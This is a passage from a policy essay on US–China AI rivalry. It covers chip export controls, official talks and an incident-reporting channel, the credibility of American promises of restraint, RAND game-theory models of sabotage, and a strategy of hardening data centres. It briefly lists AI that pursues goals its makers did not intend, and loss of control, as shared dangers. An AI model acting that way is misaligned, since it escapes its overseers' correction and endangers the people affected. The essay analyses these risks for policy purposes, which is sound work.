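China has good reasons to be patient. If its factories can make better chips in the early 2030s, it will face the United States with fewer restrictions on its computing power. Meanwhile, it can spread AI through its economy. According to most of the reports Mazarr has seen, Chinese experts consider this as important as model capability. Waiting in this way resembles the older idea of a period of strategic opportunity.

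If the H200s in Hong Kong would add a quarter to China's AI computing power, keeping them out still sets China back by about three months of growth at the worldwide rate. Beijing may think the delay is worthwhile to strengthen Chinese chipmakers, but that depends on whether they can produce the chips China needs.

A delay to Chinese EUV machines would be one reason for Beijing to reconsider. If American chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year and China's only doubles, the ratio of American to Chinese supply grows by a quarter each year, so a three-year delay would nearly double it. Another reason would be a run of American models that widened the capability gap, particularly if automated research seemed to be the cause. Mazarr thinks a single, obvious threshold on the way to superintelligence could make one side fear strategic defeat. Evidence that Washington meant to make its lead permanent could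 have the same effect, and American talk of locking in that lead provides some.

If Beijing grew impatient, it would have other options before war. The easiest would probably be to let in the waiting H200 chips, so a sudden change in China's import policy might be an early sign that officials were less confident that they had time to wait. But Beijing might also relax the rules because it felt that Huawei no longer needed protection.

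### What the two governments have agreed

The official talks have so far produced ways to communicate and some shared principles, but no limits on training, computing power or the use of AI to develop better AI. The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, dealt with technological risks and global governance. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. Xi and Trump said in Busan in 2025 that they would continue to cooperate on AI, as Tsinghua CISS recounts.

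The summits of May and September 2026 revived the official talks and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could prevent one government from blaming the other for a software failure. It would help most if both sides reported incidents before they knew the cause, but that would mean admitting problems to a rival.

The channel closely matches what Xiao Qian, who is also deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, had asked for in June. In the centre's report, Xiao warned that governments could mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack, and proposed better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety tests and confidence-building measures for military AI. Xiao's later criticism of Anthropic is therefore consistent with support for safety talks. Xiao wants the two countries to cooperate on specific dangers without using AI safety as a reason to restrict China.

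Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, is more cautious about military subjects. He thinks the two countries should build on the nuclear principle by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and by identifying the steps in the use of nuclear weapons that AI could make more dangerous. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He sees more room for agreement on civilian matters, such as how to classify risks and respond to biological threats, deepfakes and loss of control.

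Neither essay proposes that the two countries slow down frontier AI. Tsinghua CISS has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings since 2019, so its researchers know the American debate well. They may have left out a slowdown because they consider it unrealistic or bad for China, but researchers writing for foreigners also have reason to avoid proposals that Beijing has not endorsed. The published evidence suggests that Beijing might accept mainly communication and narrow safety measures, but it is a weaker guide to what Beijing would refuse in private.

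### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A broader agreement would require each side to trust the other after the balance of power had changed. Patell and Guest define restraint as an American decision not to threaten a rival's survival even if powerful AI made that easy. They argue that Beijing might doubt such a promise because the United States might have much more to gain from breaking it once AI had made the country stronger, and because American leaders might change their minds or leave office.

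Political scientists use the term "costly signals" for actions that make a promise more believable because whoever takes them stands to lose something. For instance, a government can make a promise in public, so that breaking it would be embarrassing. Suppose the United States promises not to dominate China, and would lose 10 units of reputation and trade by breaking that promise. Beijing can believe the promise if the United States would gain only 5 from dominating China, but not if AI raises that gain to 100. The loss from breaking the promise may also shrink, because a dominant country needs less goodwill from others.

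Making a sacrifice in advance to show peaceful intent does not solve the problem. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 50 to any American government, and an aggressive one expects to gain another 100 by dominating China later. A peaceful government would give up as much as 50 to prevent the attack, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 150. Beijing would learn nothing from the sacrifice, because the government it feared most would be the most willing to make it.

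Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit, which the United States could place in escrow and lose if it broke its word. But the deposit would have to be worth more than domination, and a sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial after years of AI-driven growth. The United States could also try to make domination impossible by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and Beijing would have to be sure that no secret system existed. Even systems that reliably refused might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.

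Smaller measures could still help, because Beijing is uncertain about American power and intentions. Suppose a Chinese leader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, an 80 percent chance that the United States will get one, and a 60 percent chance that it would then use that advantage against China. If these are treated as independent, the chance of all three is 38 percent. In the earlier example, a cyberattack on a rival's AI programme was worthwhile if this chance was above 30 percent. If American promises reduced the chance of hostile use from 60 to 40 percent, the combined chance would fall to 26 percent and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

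American companies could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Diplomats could meet regularly to renew the promise as officials changed. Private assurances are easy to give, so they would be weak evidence on their own, but repeated contact would at least let Washington see whether Beijing believed them.

Export controls make it harder for the United States to reassure Beijing that it will not abuse its lead in AI, because restricting chips is meant to make that lead last. The controls may still be worthwhile for the time they gain, but they make American promises somewhat less credible.

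### RAND's models and the case for riding it out

In Root's models for RAND, rivals tend towards mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The possibility of new "wonder weapons" makes restraint less likely. So does repeated play, which is more surprising, because players who expect to meet again can often reward cooperation. But rivals might choose restraint, even without much trust, when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, including misuse of AI, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

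A shared danger can make restraint the better choice even in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each country gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore better by 1 whatever the other country does. Now suppose that each country that races also causes an expected loss of h to both. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, but racing alone is worth 5 − h, a race by both is worth 1 − 2h to each, and holding back alone is worth −h. If h is greater than 1, holding back is better whatever the other country does.

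But governments would have to believe in that loss, and they might disagree about its size. If Washington put h at 1.5 and Beijing put it at 0.5, only Washington would hold back. A serious accident could bring their estimates closer, but it might come too late to prevent a larger one. Root's more hopeful result also concerns cooperation on nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of other hands. The two countries could agree on that while racing each other.

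A country can also prepare in case restraint fails. If it can survive an attack, it does not have to act on every alarming report. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new military uses of AI by its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller took inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

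Mazarr proposes a similar strategy but adds formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to invest enough to avoid falling far behind, disperse and hide parts of its AI infrastructure, and improve its intelligence on Chinese progress. If China copied these measures, hiding data centres could undermine the intelligence efforts, because each country would know less about the other.

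Either country can begin protecting its data centres without the other's agreement. If both did, neither could expect to gain much from a surprise attack, and China could wait for better chips with less fear of losing the ones it had. But Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is not meant to slow AI development, so it would give safety researchers none of the extra time that Amodei and Lifland want.
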